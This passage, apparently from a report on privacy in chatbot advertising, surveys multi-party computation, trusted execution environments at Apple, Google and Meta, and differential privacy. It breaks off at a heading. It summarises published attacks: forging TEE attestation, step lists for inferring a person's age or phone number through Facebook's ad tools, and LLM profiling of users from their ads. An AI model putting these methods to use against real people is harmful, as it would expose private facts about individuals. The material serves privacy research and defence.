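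*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to secure AI services, reports that PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, needed about five minutes per token. It used three computers and assumed that all of them followed the protocol. Most tests of cryptographic methods use models no larger than BERT, and the methods remain orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. Some systems do much of the work before the user's question arrives, so their reported speeds can be misleading. *FuseFSS* (2026), for example, reports the resources used to generate keys for each run separately from the time the user waits.

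Small networks are more promising for ads. In *Federated Inference* (2026), two parties ran the smaller of two test networks in 72 to 131 milliseconds and the larger in 0.5 to 4.6 seconds. With five parties, the times rose to several seconds. These figures exclude network delay. PriCoRec, the system that splits ranking between cloud and phone, did all its ranking in about 5 to 10 milliseconds. None of these timings includes an ad auction, which would also have to compare bids.

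MPC protects the tenant only if at least some of the operators are independent of each other. If the platform runs both servers, it can add the two shares, 62 and 53, and recover the tenant's number.

Adding up reports takes much less computation than running a model, and companies have tried using multi-party computation (MPC) to do it. In 2024 Mozilla tested a system in its Firefox browser that measured how well ads worked. The browser split each report into shares, and Mozilla and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group ran the system that combined the shares into totals for advertisers.

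### Trusted execution environments

A TEE lets a server compute on readable data at nearly full speed. The processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the server's operating system and administrators don't have, and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

The tenant also needs to know that the server really has such a chip and is running the promised program. Remote attestation provides this evidence:

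1. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code, called a measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key tied to the chip, and the chip's maker vouches for that key.
3. The tenant's phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the question so that only that program can read it.

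Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared language models running with and without a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the same machine. With a TEE, a well-configured system processed about 1–3% less text, and systems with standard settings processed 30–40% less. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, cites an overhead of 4–8% on an older Nvidia chip. Either slowdown is tiny compared with the hours that homomorphic encryption takes, which helps explain why the large companies have chosen TEEs for private AI.

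### What Apple, Google and Meta run

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements: servers keep no data after answering, technology enforces the guarantees, administrators have no special access, attackers can't single out one user, and outsiders can check the software. Apple first built the system on its own chips. In 2026 the company began extending the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics chips and Intel processors with a TEE called TDX. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

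Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. Relays run by other companies hide the user's internet address, and a separate server checks the device, so the question arrives without the user's identity. The service's ordinary processors use SEV-SNP, a TEE from the chipmaker AMD. The models run on Google's own AI chips, which Google says offer protection "comparable to a typical TEE".

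NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025) describes a security review that Google commissioned. Ten consultants spent a combined 100 days on it. The full report warns that timing patterns in the relay might help someone identify users. At launch, outsiders couldn't inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to allow it later.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains how WhatsApp can summarise messages or suggest replies without letting Meta read them. The system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia chips. The phone connects through an outside relay and checks the server's software against a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for private conversations with Meta AI.

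Meta's system deliberately sends some text outside the TEE. When an answer requires current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. The tenant's question could become the query "notice period eviction three weeks late rent". Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and lets users turn search off. A query containing the landlord's name and address could still identify the tenant.

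The three companies describe using their systems for assistants, summaries and writing tools, not for choosing ads. PPC Land (2026) points out that if Meta's design works, Meta can't use Incognito Chat for ad targeting. It can use ordinary chats with Meta AI, so the protection depends on which kind of chat the tenant opens.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs that these services use. The attacks below all assume that the attacker already controls the server's software, which TEEs are meant to withstand.

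| Attack | Physical access | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Yes, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys for attestation |
| DDRop, September 2026 | One short visit, with $159 of parts | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX; interfered with AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior, September 2026 | No | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
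| SKYFALL, November 2026 | No | Recovered data that protected AMD machines had left in the processor's cache |

Forged attestation is especially serious because the tenant's phone would then send the question to a machine that only appears to be protected. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, which depends on the processor's attestation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works because the processor can't tell whether its encrypted memory is up to date. A small circuit board makes the memory ignore some changes, so the processor uses old data as if it were new. The researchers suggest that a data-centre employee, a supplier or a government could get the brief access needed to install the board.

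The attacks in *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* matter more if the operator is dishonest, because the operator could run either one without opening the server. *When Agents Handle Secrets* adds that a language model reads memory in a predictable sequence as it generates text, and that researchers have not systematically studied what this could reveal when the model runs inside a TEE.

The chipmakers have responded differently to physical and software attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, states that AMD doesn't plan a fix because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't intend to issue one either. AMD issued an official vulnerability number for SKYFALL, which needs only software. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it.

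AMD leaves physical security to the data centre's owner. Meta owns the servers that run Private Processing, so the promise that Meta can't read the messages depends partly on how well Meta guards its data centres. The relay makes an attack less useful, because Meta can't choose which machine receives the tenant's request. Someone who compromised a few machines would see an arbitrary selection of requests without account names.

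Apple tries to limit the damage by not relying on the TEE alone. It keeps a record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers. An attacker who forged Intel's attestation would still have to get past the other supplier's.

Attestation can also fail without any flaw in the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised machine without the user noticing. This is possible because the protocol proves which software is running but not which machine it is running on. None of the seven methods the researchers tested for tying the proof to the connection prevented the attack.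 The article lists Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems.

None of these findings shows that anyone has read a real user's messages on the three services. A particular service may also use newer hardware or extra checks that block some of the attacks.

### Where advertising already uses these methods

Google matches advertisers' customer lists inside a TEE. According to its help page on confidential matching, this is the default for customer lists that advertisers connect directly. Software in the TEE compares the lender's list with Google's accounts, discards the entries that match nobody, and produces an audience list that the lender can use for ads.

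As with private set intersection, this protects the lender's customers who don't have Google accounts, but Google still learns that the tenant is on the list.

Advertisers who encrypt their lists can require attestation before Google's software decrypts them. Encryption is optional, and advertisers who skip it don't get that proof for their own data. They can still read Google's published matching code and the *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, an outside review of the underlying system, which Google commissioned from NCC Group in 2025.

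Google also uses a TEE when it builds customer lists from purchases on an advertiser's website. The website's tag encrypts the customer's details and sends them to Google with the usual conversion report. Floodlight and Google Analytics, two of Google's other measurement tools, don't use a TEE.

Google built the Aggregation Service, part of its Privacy Sandbox, to measure ads privately. Browsers sent encrypted reports about ads, and software in a TEE combined them into totals for advertisers. NCC Group reviewed the design and tried to attack it as a malicious advertising company might. In 2023, it found that Google had fixed the problems NCC Group had reported. Google has since retired the browser features that produced the reports. It had also planned to run some Protected Audience auctions in TEEs.

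### Who receives the result

Each technique hides the data during the computation and then gives the result to somebody.

| Technique | Who receives the result | What the result could reveal about the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | The server | The tenant's update, if the server can subtract everyone else's |
| Homomorphic encryption | The tenant's phone | Nothing, until the phone requests an ad or reports one |
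| Multi-party computation | Whoever the protocol names, such as an advertiser | Whether the tenant bought something, if the total covers too few people |
| TEE | Whoever the program sends it to | That the tenant is on a lender's list |

Even a perfectly secure computation can reveal a private fact, because the fact may be part of the correct result. Suppose a platform ran the invented auction entirely under homomorphic encryption. The phone would decrypt the answer, "loan ad", and the platform would learn nothing from the computation. But the phone would still have to report that the ad appeared, and as with on-device selection, that report would give the platform a clue to what the tenant wrote.

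The program running in a TEE determines what information leaves it. A company could publish a program that reads people's chats and returns one label for each person, such as "short of money". Attestation would confirm that the server was running that program, and the company could truthfully say that none of its staff had read any of the messages.

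## What do the ads shown and the clicks on them reveal?

Encryption can hide how a computer chose the loan ad, but the ad still has to appear on the tenant's screen. If the tenant's chats affected the choice, the ad is evidence of what those chats contained. This is true whether a server, a protected chip or the tenant's own phone made the choice, because the ad is the same.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are behind on their rent, and a loan ad reaches 40% of them and 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, 200 are behind on rent, and 80 of them see the ad. Of the other 9,800, 98 see it. That makes 178 viewers, 80 of whom are behind on rent:

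chance that a viewer is behind on rent = (0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 45%

A flatmate who sees the ad on the tenant's screen and knows these figures can raise their estimate that the tenant is behind on rent from 2% to 45%. This is far from proof, since more than half of the people who see the ad are up to date with their rent. Not seeing the ad is a much weaker clue and lowers the estimate to about 1.2%.

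Seeing the ad is strong evidence that someone is behind on rent because the ad reaches such people 40 times as often as it reaches others. If it reached 40% of everyone, seeing it would leave the estimate at 2%, but the lender would be advertising to thousands of people who don't need a loan. More accurate targeting therefore makes each ad reveal more about the people who see it.

An observer also needs some idea of the two percentages. A flatmate can only guess them from the wording of the ad, but someone who collects ads from thousands of people and knows which of those people are behind on rent can measure the percentages.

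### What the advertiser learns from a click

The lender can't see the tenant's screen, and ChatGPT reports impressions to advertisers only as totals, but a click brings one particular visitor to the lender's site. If 3% of viewers who are behind on rent clicked on the ad, compared with 1% of other viewers, 10,000 users would produce an average of 2.4 clicks from people behind on rent and about 1 from everyone else. A visitor who arrived through the ad would then have a 71% chance of being behind on rent. OpenAI promises to keep conversations private, and the lender hasn't seen this one, but it can attach its conclusion to a name once the visitor fills in an application form.

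With a strict targeting rule, the lender doesn't need to calculate anything. If a platform shows a campaign only to people on a list of those who missed a payment last year, everyone who clicks is on that list. A minimum audience size, such as OpenAI's 25,000 matched users, makes it harder to tell which user clicked, but it doesn't hide what everyone on the list has in common.

ChatGPT's context hints are looser than a list, but the advertiser writes them and so knows what the platform was trying to match. A lender could run the same harmless ad, "Plan your monthly budget", in two campaigns, with one hint describing people who are cutting their household spending and the other describing people planning a holiday. If each campaign had its own tracking link, the lender could tell from a visitor's link which description ChatGPT had matched to the conversation, although the visitor would see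 nothing to suggest this.

The match can also depend on earlier parts of the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a custom LLM to interpret what a person wants over several turns and to run the auction. However, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ads also appear in unrelated conversations. Poor matching unintentionally gives people some privacy. If the loan ad reached 10% of users who were up to date with their rent instead of 1%, a viewer's chance of being behind would fall from 45% to about 8%.

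Advertisers' websites also send information back to the platform. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT advertisers face 10 days to opt out of automatic advanced matching* (2026), OpenAI's pixel now by default uses hashed customer details from website forms to connect purchases and sign-ups with ads. OpenAI turned this on for existing pixels on 17 August 2026. If the lender hasn't opted out, it learns something about the tenant's conversation, and OpenAI learns that the tenant applied for a loan.

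### Ads aimed at one person

In 2010 Facebook's executives were telling users that advertisers got no access to their personal information. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist then at Stanford, tested this by becoming an advertiser. Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, describes the method:

1. Find a combination of targeting criteria that only one person fits.
2. Run several identical ads for that person, each with a different value for the fact you want to know.
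3. Check the campaign reports to see which ad recorded an impression.

Korolova used targeted ads to find the age of a friend who had hidden her birthday from everyone on Facebook. The friend was the only person at her small workplace who had gone to a particular college, so those two facts were enough to single her out. Korolova ran five ads, one for each age from 33 to 37, and only the ad for 35-year-olds appeared. That was the correct age, and finding it cost a few cents. The same method correctly revealed the sexual orientation of a woman Korolova wasn't connected to, who had shared it only with friends. Neither woman had to click on an ad or even notice it.

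Clicks could reveal things a person had never told Facebook. An attacker could show one colleague an ad offering confidential counselling for marital difficulties and see whether they clicked. Korolova tested this only with harmless questions, such as whether someone was hiring. In all, she ran more than 30 campaigns for under $10.

Within a week of hearing about the attacks, Facebook told advertisers to choose a broader audience if a campaign would reach fewer than about 20 people. Korolova pointed out that an attacker could create more than 20 fake accounts with the same workplace and college as the victim, then ignore their impressions. The attacker could also target a slightly larger group and put the victim's name in the ad.

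Korolova's preferred fix was for Facebook to match ads using only the information that a person had made public. An impression would then reveal nothing that a visitor to the person's profile couldn't see. But this restriction would make Facebook's targeting worse and give the company a reason to push people to make more of their profiles public. Korolova knew of no complete protection against inferences from clicks, and concluded that it was safest not to click on ads.

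In 2018 Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that, despite the limit of 20, advertisers could still reach specific individuals with Facebook's newer tools. In *Unique on Facebook* (2021), González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues ran 21 campaigns and found that an advertiser who knew enough of a person's interests could show an ad to that person alone, without their name, email address or phone number.

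### Leaks from the size of an audience

Facebook's tools also leaked personal data to people who never bought an ad. When an advertiser uploaded a custom audience, Facebook reported roughly how many active users it matched. *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, 2018) showed how to use these estimates to find someone's phone number.

The attack relied on two features. Facebook rounded the number, for example to the nearest ten, and always rounded the same audience in the same way. It also counted each person once, even if the list contained both their email address and their phone number. Weis, in *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising*, a 2019 talk by an engineer who had worked on Facebook's response, gives a simplified version:

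1. Upload a list of every local phone number with a 4 as its third digit.
2. Add other people to the list until one more would make the reported size jump by ten.
3. Add the victim's email address.
4. If the size jumps, the victim is new to the list, so the third digit isn't 4. If it stays the same, Facebook has recognised the victim as someone already on the list, so the third digit is 4.

To work out seven digits of a phone number, an attacker needs 70 lists of a million numbers, one for each possible value of each digit, and can reuse the lists for other victims. Venkatadri and colleagues recovered the phone numbers of 11 of 14 volunteers in Boston and all 8 in France, in under 20 minutes each once the lists were ready. Of the three people whose numbers they couldn't recover, one had never given Facebook a number and two had given more than one. They also set up a website with Facebook's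 tracking pixel and recovered the numbers of nine out of ten volunteers who visited it and whose accounts could be matched. The attacks cost nothing, and the victims had no way of noticing them.

Facebook's short-term fix was to stop reporting sizes for audiences that mixed different kinds of contact details. Weis recalls that even after this small change, hundreds of customers asked why their estimates had disappeared. The researchers had suggested changing how Facebook removed duplicates. Weis rejects this idea because advertisers would then see inflated audience sizes and might sue.

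The same research team later found that an attacker could use the rounding to learn facts about one person on a list, such as an interest Facebook had assigned to them. MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences* reports that Facebook withdrew the estimates in response. Facebook had restored them by the time of Weis's talk, and Weis didn't know what protections it had added. In another paper, *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, researchers used the advertising tools to check whether an advertiser could reach somebody through a given phone number or email address.

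Minimum audience sizes didn't stop these attacks. In 2018 the minimum was 20 people on Facebook, 100 on LinkedIn and Pinterest, 500 on Twitter and 1,000 on Google. An attacker could reach any of these by adding names from public voter records. OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 is much higher, but the "Exclusion only" label described earlier could work as the same kind of threshold if OpenAI applies it exactly. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI told 404 Media that "advertisers cannot see which individuals matched", but Facebook's advertisers couldn't see that either.

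### Rebuilding a profile from the ads someone sees

An observer who isn't an advertiser can learn about a person from the ads that person sees. In 2012, Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran tested how much of a person's Google interest profile they could rebuild from those ads (*Betrayed by Your Ads!*). Google let users see the interests it had assigned to them, so the researchers could check their guesses.

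Researchers took the browsing records of 40 volunteers and visited 30 websites from each record to build a Google profile. They then visited other sites and collected the ads shown there. They discarded any ad that matched the topic of its page or that appeared regardless of the profile, since those ads revealed nothing about the person. Google's own software sorted the remaining ads into interests.

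In one test, the other sites had little to do with the person's interests, as when someone browses for work on an office network the employer can monitor. The table gives the results after 15 sites.

| What the observer used | Guessed interests that were right | Person's interests found |
|---|---|---|
| Sites visited at work | 14% | 9% |
| Ads on those sites | 79% | 58% |

These figures are for broad interests such as travel. For exact categories, such as beaches and islands, only 13% of the guesses from ads were right. An employer could learn that somebody had been looking at travel sites, but would usually be wrong about what they were looking for. Even a broad category can be sensitive. In one example, the ads revealed an interest in dating.

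Castelluccia and colleagues also left out retargeted ads, which can reveal more. Someone who searches for hotels in Vigo, Spain, may see ads for hotels there for weeks, and an onlooker can infer from them where the person plans to go.

Google didn't encrypt the ads at that time, so anyone on the same network could read them. TLS now hides most ads from the network, but not from software on the person's device.

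### 891 Facebook users and a language model

*When Ads Become Profiles*, by Baiyu Chen and colleagues, examines an attack that uses a browser extension. Extensions such as ad blockers and coupon finders need permission to read web pages. A dishonest developer could use that permission to copy the ads a person sees, then use an LLM to guess who the person is.

The researchers used data from the Australian Ad Observatory instead of building such an extension. The project's volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded their Facebook ads between 2021 and 2023. They also answered questions about themselves, so the researchers could check the LLM's guesses. After filtering, the data covered 891 people and 435,314 ad impressions.

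The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash without any extra training:

1. The model looks at the image and text of each ad, writes a caption, and lists the ad's style, its product categories and any brands or places it names.
2. Software groups the ads into 63,864 sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than 389 seconds. From the descriptions of the ads in a session, about seven on average, the model guesses six facts about the person and explains its reasoning.
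3. The model reads its explanations for all of a person's sessions and makes a final guess.

According to the abstract, LLMs can "accurately reconstruct complex user private attributes", including party preference, employment and education. To support this, the researchers compare the model with a rule that always gives the most common answer in Australia's census or, for party preference, its election survey. But the volunteers were unlike the Australian population. Most were men, more than three-quarters had degrees, and only 28 of the 891 preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, which the rule predicts for everyone. A fairer test is to compare the model with the most common answer among the volunteers, which can be worked out from the group's published make-up.

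| Attribute (number of options) | Commonest answer nationally | Commonest answer among volunteers | Gemini, ads in order | Gemini, order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 36% | 64% | 75% | 70% |
| Age (7) | 21% | 21% | 41% | 38% |
| Income (12) | 9% | 16% | 9% | 10% |
| Education (3) | 22% | 42% | 45% | 43% |
| Employment (3) | 57% | 57% | 62% | 61% |
| Party (5) | 3% | 37% | 40% | 40% |

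Giving the model some background on Australia raised its accuracy to 76% for gender and 42% for party. The model did well on gender and age. Its age guesses were off by an average of 0.85 brackets, mostly of ten years each, whereas always guessing 45 to 54 would be off by about 1.6. For education, employment and party, it was only three to five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. For income, it did worse than always guessing the most common answer, and about as well as picking one of the 12 brackets at random.

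This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because a real attacker wouldn't know that the group contained so many men or so few Coalition voters. When every party counts equally, the model's F1 score for party was 24%, while always answering "Labor" would score about 11%. So the ads carried some information about politics, but too little to identify most people's party.

The shuffled results come from giving the model the same ads in a different order. The order helped a little with gender and age and hardly at all with the rest, so most of the information is in which ads a person sees. Shuffling doesn't test whether the ads contain any information about the person, which the researchers could have tested by giving the model somebody else's ads.

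### How the model compared with people

Six people also guessed the same facts from the ads in 100 sessions. They saw the images, while the models read Gemini's descriptions.

| Attribute | Six people, average | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74% | 60% | 76% | 75% |
| Age | 22% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Income | 9% | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Education | 34% | 47% | 46% | 51% |
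| Employment | 38% | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| Party | 25% | 32% | 25% | 31% |

The models were clearly better than people at guessing education and employment. GPT-5's lead on gender was about two sessions out of 100, which could easily be luck. On party, the people and the models would all have done better by always answering "Labor", since the 100 sessions roughly matched the make-up of the whole group.

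The researchers also conclude that an attacker doesn't need to watch anyone for long, but the evidence for this is weak. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed gender correctly 59% of the time from a single session, while always guessing "male" would have been right for 64% of the volunteers who answered "male" or "female". Its accuracy rose to 75% only when it combined all of a person's sessions, which averaged nearly 500 ads per person.

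The claim about cost is much better supported. The model processed 100 sessions in 138 seconds for 18 cents. A person took about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. An attacker with a popular extension could therefore afford to profile every user, even if many of the guesses were wrong.

The results may not carry over to today's ads. The volunteers used Facebook on desktop computers, and the reported scores combine ads from before and after 2022, when Meta stopped letting advertisers target sensitive interests such as health, religion and politics. Chen and colleagues argue that ads would still reveal private facts, because the platform learns who responds to each one. A betting company may ask Facebook to reach all adults, but if poorer people click more, Facebook will show them more of the company's ads. The researchers found that gambling ads appeared more often to socioeconomically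 vulnerable people. Attackers also have better models now. In the 100-session test, GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on gender by 16 points, so the older model's results for full histories could understate the risk.

A malicious browser extension that can read the loan ad in the tenant's chatbot can also read the question about eviction above it, so it wouldn't need to infer anything from the ad. Ads matter more when they appear away from the activity they reflect, as when a Facebook ad reflects what a person did on other websites or in a chat with Meta AI.

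### Bids that reveal the prompt

If advertisers bid on each question, as in some of the proposed chatbot auctions described earlier, every bidder would generally receive the tenant's question, including those that lost. A company could collect questions by bidding one cent every time, without ever showing an ad.

The broad genres that Xu and colleagues propose would prevent this but reduce accuracy. A budget airline would pay more to reach a family looking for cheap seats than to reach a business traveller, but a single bid on "airlines" covers both. Narrower genres would reduce this error but make each ad more revealing. An ad that won in "loans for people behind on rent" reveals much more than one that won in "personal finance". Computing time is a smaller problem, since their auction with 100,000 advertisers and 100 places for ads took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

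The price of a click can also reveal something about the platform's prediction for a person. In the invented auction, the lender pays about $3.07 because the platform divides the rival's expected revenue of 9 cents by the tenant's predicted click rate of 2.9%. At a predicted rate of 5%, the price would be $1.80, so a low price suggests that the platform expected this person to click. This evidence is weak because the lender doesn't know the rival's bid. If a report gives only total spending, the lender can't see the price of an individual click unless the campaign had just one.

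### Making ads less revealing

A platform could make the loan ad less revealing by showing it to more people who don't need it. It could ask for a broader audience, or it could keep the narrow targeting and add decoys, which are copies of the ad shown to people at random. In the example with 10,000 users, the results would be:

| Who sees the loan ad | Viewers behind on rent | Other viewers | Chance that a viewer is behind on rent |
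|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow targeting | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| Broader targeting, reaching 10% of other users | 80 | 980 | 8% |
| Narrow targeting, plus decoys for a random 5% of all users | 86 | 583 | 13% |

Broader targeting uses 1,060 ad spaces instead of 178 to reach the same 80 people. The lender bears the cost of the extra spaces if it pays for impressions, and the platform bears it if the lender pays only for clicks. With decoys, the platform gives up about 490 spaces it could have sold to other advertisers.

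Decoys also give less protection when someone sees the ads over several days. Suppose the platform draws a new random 5% every day, and the tenant's flatmate sees the loan ad on three days out of five. If the days are independent, the chance that the tenant is behind on rent rises to about 74%, because a random decoy would rarely appear that often. Some people who receive a decoy will also have to explain to a partner or an employer why they are seeing loan ads.

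People can protect themselves by opting out of targeted ads, deleting cookies or blocking ads, as Castelluccia and colleagues suggest. An ad blocker removes the ads from the screen, but its developer has the access that Chen and colleagues worry about.

A platform could also show only contextual ads. In the invented auction, this would cut the platform's expected revenue by 23%, from 11.7 to 9.0 cents an impression. On a news site, an onlooker would learn no more from the ad than from the article beside it, but in a chatbot the text beside the ad is the person's own question. If ChatGPT matches a lender's hint to the current conversation and the tenant clicks, the lender can still infer that the tenant was asking about money.

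## Can differential privacy limit what models and reports reveal?

Minimum audience sizes and broader targeting make ads and reports less revealing, but neither limits what someone can learn by combining several reports. Suppose a platform tells advertisers how many people in an audience clicked on an ad, as long as the audience has at least 25,000 people. The lender wants to know whether the tenant clicked on the loan ad, so it asks about two audiences that differ by one person:

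| Audience | People | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's list, with the tenant | 25,001 | 612 |
| The same list, without the tenant | 25,000 | 611 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

A lender can learn whether a tenant clicked by comparing the click counts of two audiences that differ only by that tenant. A minimum audience size doesn't prevent this, even if the minimum is a million, because the lender could add the same names to both lists.

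Random noise helps hide the tenant's contribution. If the platform randomly changes each count, typically by about 1 in either direction, the lender might receive 611.2 and 612.4. It can't tell whether the gap comes from the tenant or from the noise, yet both totals are still accurate to well under 1%. But a lender that asked the same two questions 400 times could average out the noise, so the platform also has to limit the number of answers it gives.

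### What epsilon promises

Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on what all the answers together can reveal about one record. Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2022), in *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, a Google study, give the standard definition. Let A be a procedure that uses randomness, such as training a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible results:

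Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. Denison and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records. The noisy counts above have an ε of 1 and a δ of zero.

*What does ε-differential privacy mean?* connects the formula to Bayes' rule. When δ is zero, e^ε is the most by which a result can multiply an attacker's odds that the record is in the data. The table shows the highest certainty an attacker could reach:

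| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.99% |

An ε of 1 is a meaningful limit, while an ε of 8 guarantees very little, so "differentially private" means little unless the company also gives the number. The value sets an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, even one who knows every other record in the data, and most attackers would learn less. The US standards agency NIST published its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge privacy claims, and gives the example of a software vendor that guarantees nobody can re-identify a person in a database.

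*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two useful properties of differential privacy. The first is composition: privacy losses accumulate in a way that a company can track. Under the simplest rule the epsilons add up, so 400 answers about the tenant at ε = 1 each give a total of ε = 400. The second is that later calculations can't weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the data. A platform could send a privately trained model to millions of phones, and the guarantee would still limit what anyone could learn from the weights through membership inference.

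### Clipping, noise and a running total

The usual way to train a model under this limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. For each record in a batch, compute a separate gradient.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the size of the batch.
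4. Update the model, add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

The tenant's gradient from the earlier example shows why clipping and noise are both needed. In that example, a server recovered the tenant's three numbers by dividing each gradient entry by the bias entry. Here C is 1, and the last row adds one made-up noise sample.

| | Weeks behind | Loan ads opened | Weekly hours | Bias | What division returns |
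|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | −2.913 | −1.942 | −19.42 | −0.971 | 3, 2, 20 |
| After clipping | −0.147 | −0.098 | −0.983 | −0.049 | 3, 2, 20 |
| After noise | 0.473 | −1.198 | −0.633 | 0.761 | 0.6, −1.6, −0.8 |

Clipping alone hides nothing here, because it shrinks all four numbers by the same factor. But it limits how much each record can contribute, so a fixed amount of noise is enough to hide any one record.

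The noise is much larger than one person's gradient, but it matters much less to the total from thousands of people. Denison and colleagues used this to improve a click model at ε = 0.5. Its AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.774 when they increased the batch size from 1,024 to 16,384 records, made more passes over the data and loosened the clipping limit. They also calculated the running total of privacy loss more precisely, so they needed less noise for the same ε.

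DP-SGD limits what other people can learn from the finished model, but the company that runs it still reads every record. In federated learning, phones can also hide their updates from the server by adding noise before they send them. But if 10,000 phones each add enough noise to hide their own update, the total contains 100 times as much noise as it would if someone had added it once at the end. With secure aggregation, each phone can add only a small share of the noise, because the server sees only the total, which contains enough noise to protect each update.

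### One click or one person

Denison and colleagues treat two training sets as neighbours if they differ in one example, which in a click model is one ad impression and its outcome. The guarantee therefore applies to a single impression, but the tenant may have seen many loan ads. If ε = 0.5 for one impression, an attacker who starts from even odds can become at most 62% sure that the impression was in the data. For ten impressions together, ε rises to 5, and the attacker can become up to 99.3% sure that they were in the data.

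To protect a whole person rather than a single record, a company has to clip the combined contribution of all that person's records and add noise scaled to the clipping limit. This usually reduces accuracy more than protecting single records does, because the data contains fewer people than records. Federated learning suits this approach because each phone sends one update per round, which it can clip as a whole. Someone with a phone and a tablet would still count as two people.

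Other definitions protect less than a whole record. Label differential privacy protects only the outcome, such as whether the tenant applied for the loan. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) studies an intermediate case in which only some of the information about each impression is sensitive. For example, a platform might treat the page where the ad appeared as known and protect what the person did on other sites. This makes the model more accurate, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything the platform has classed as not sensitive.

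### What ad models lose

Denison and colleagues compared differentially private training with ordinary training on three tasks: predicting clicks, predicting whether a click leads to a conversion, and predicting how many conversions follow. They used a public dataset from the ad company Criteo for clicks and private data for the other two. The table shows how much differential privacy increased the error.

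| ε | Clicks | Conversions | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 10% | 97% |
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 68% |
| 10 | 6% | 7% | 61% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% | 41% |

For click prediction, the error is the chance that the model ranks an ad that wasn't clicked above one that was. It rose from 19.4% without differential privacy to about 22.5% at ε = 0.5. Whether a platform would accept this increase depends on how much revenue each mistake costs, which the study doesn't estimate. Accuracy fell much more for predictions of the number of conversions.

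Even at ε = 50, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful, the click model made about 6% more errors. Noise is therefore probably not the only cause of the accuracy loss, because clipping also distorts what the model learns. The figures also leave out the privacy lost by trying many training settings and keeping the best. They apply to single impressions in a 2022 click model that didn't use an LLM, so they are little help in estimating the accuracy loss from protecting all of a person's data in a system that reads chats.

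### What language models lose

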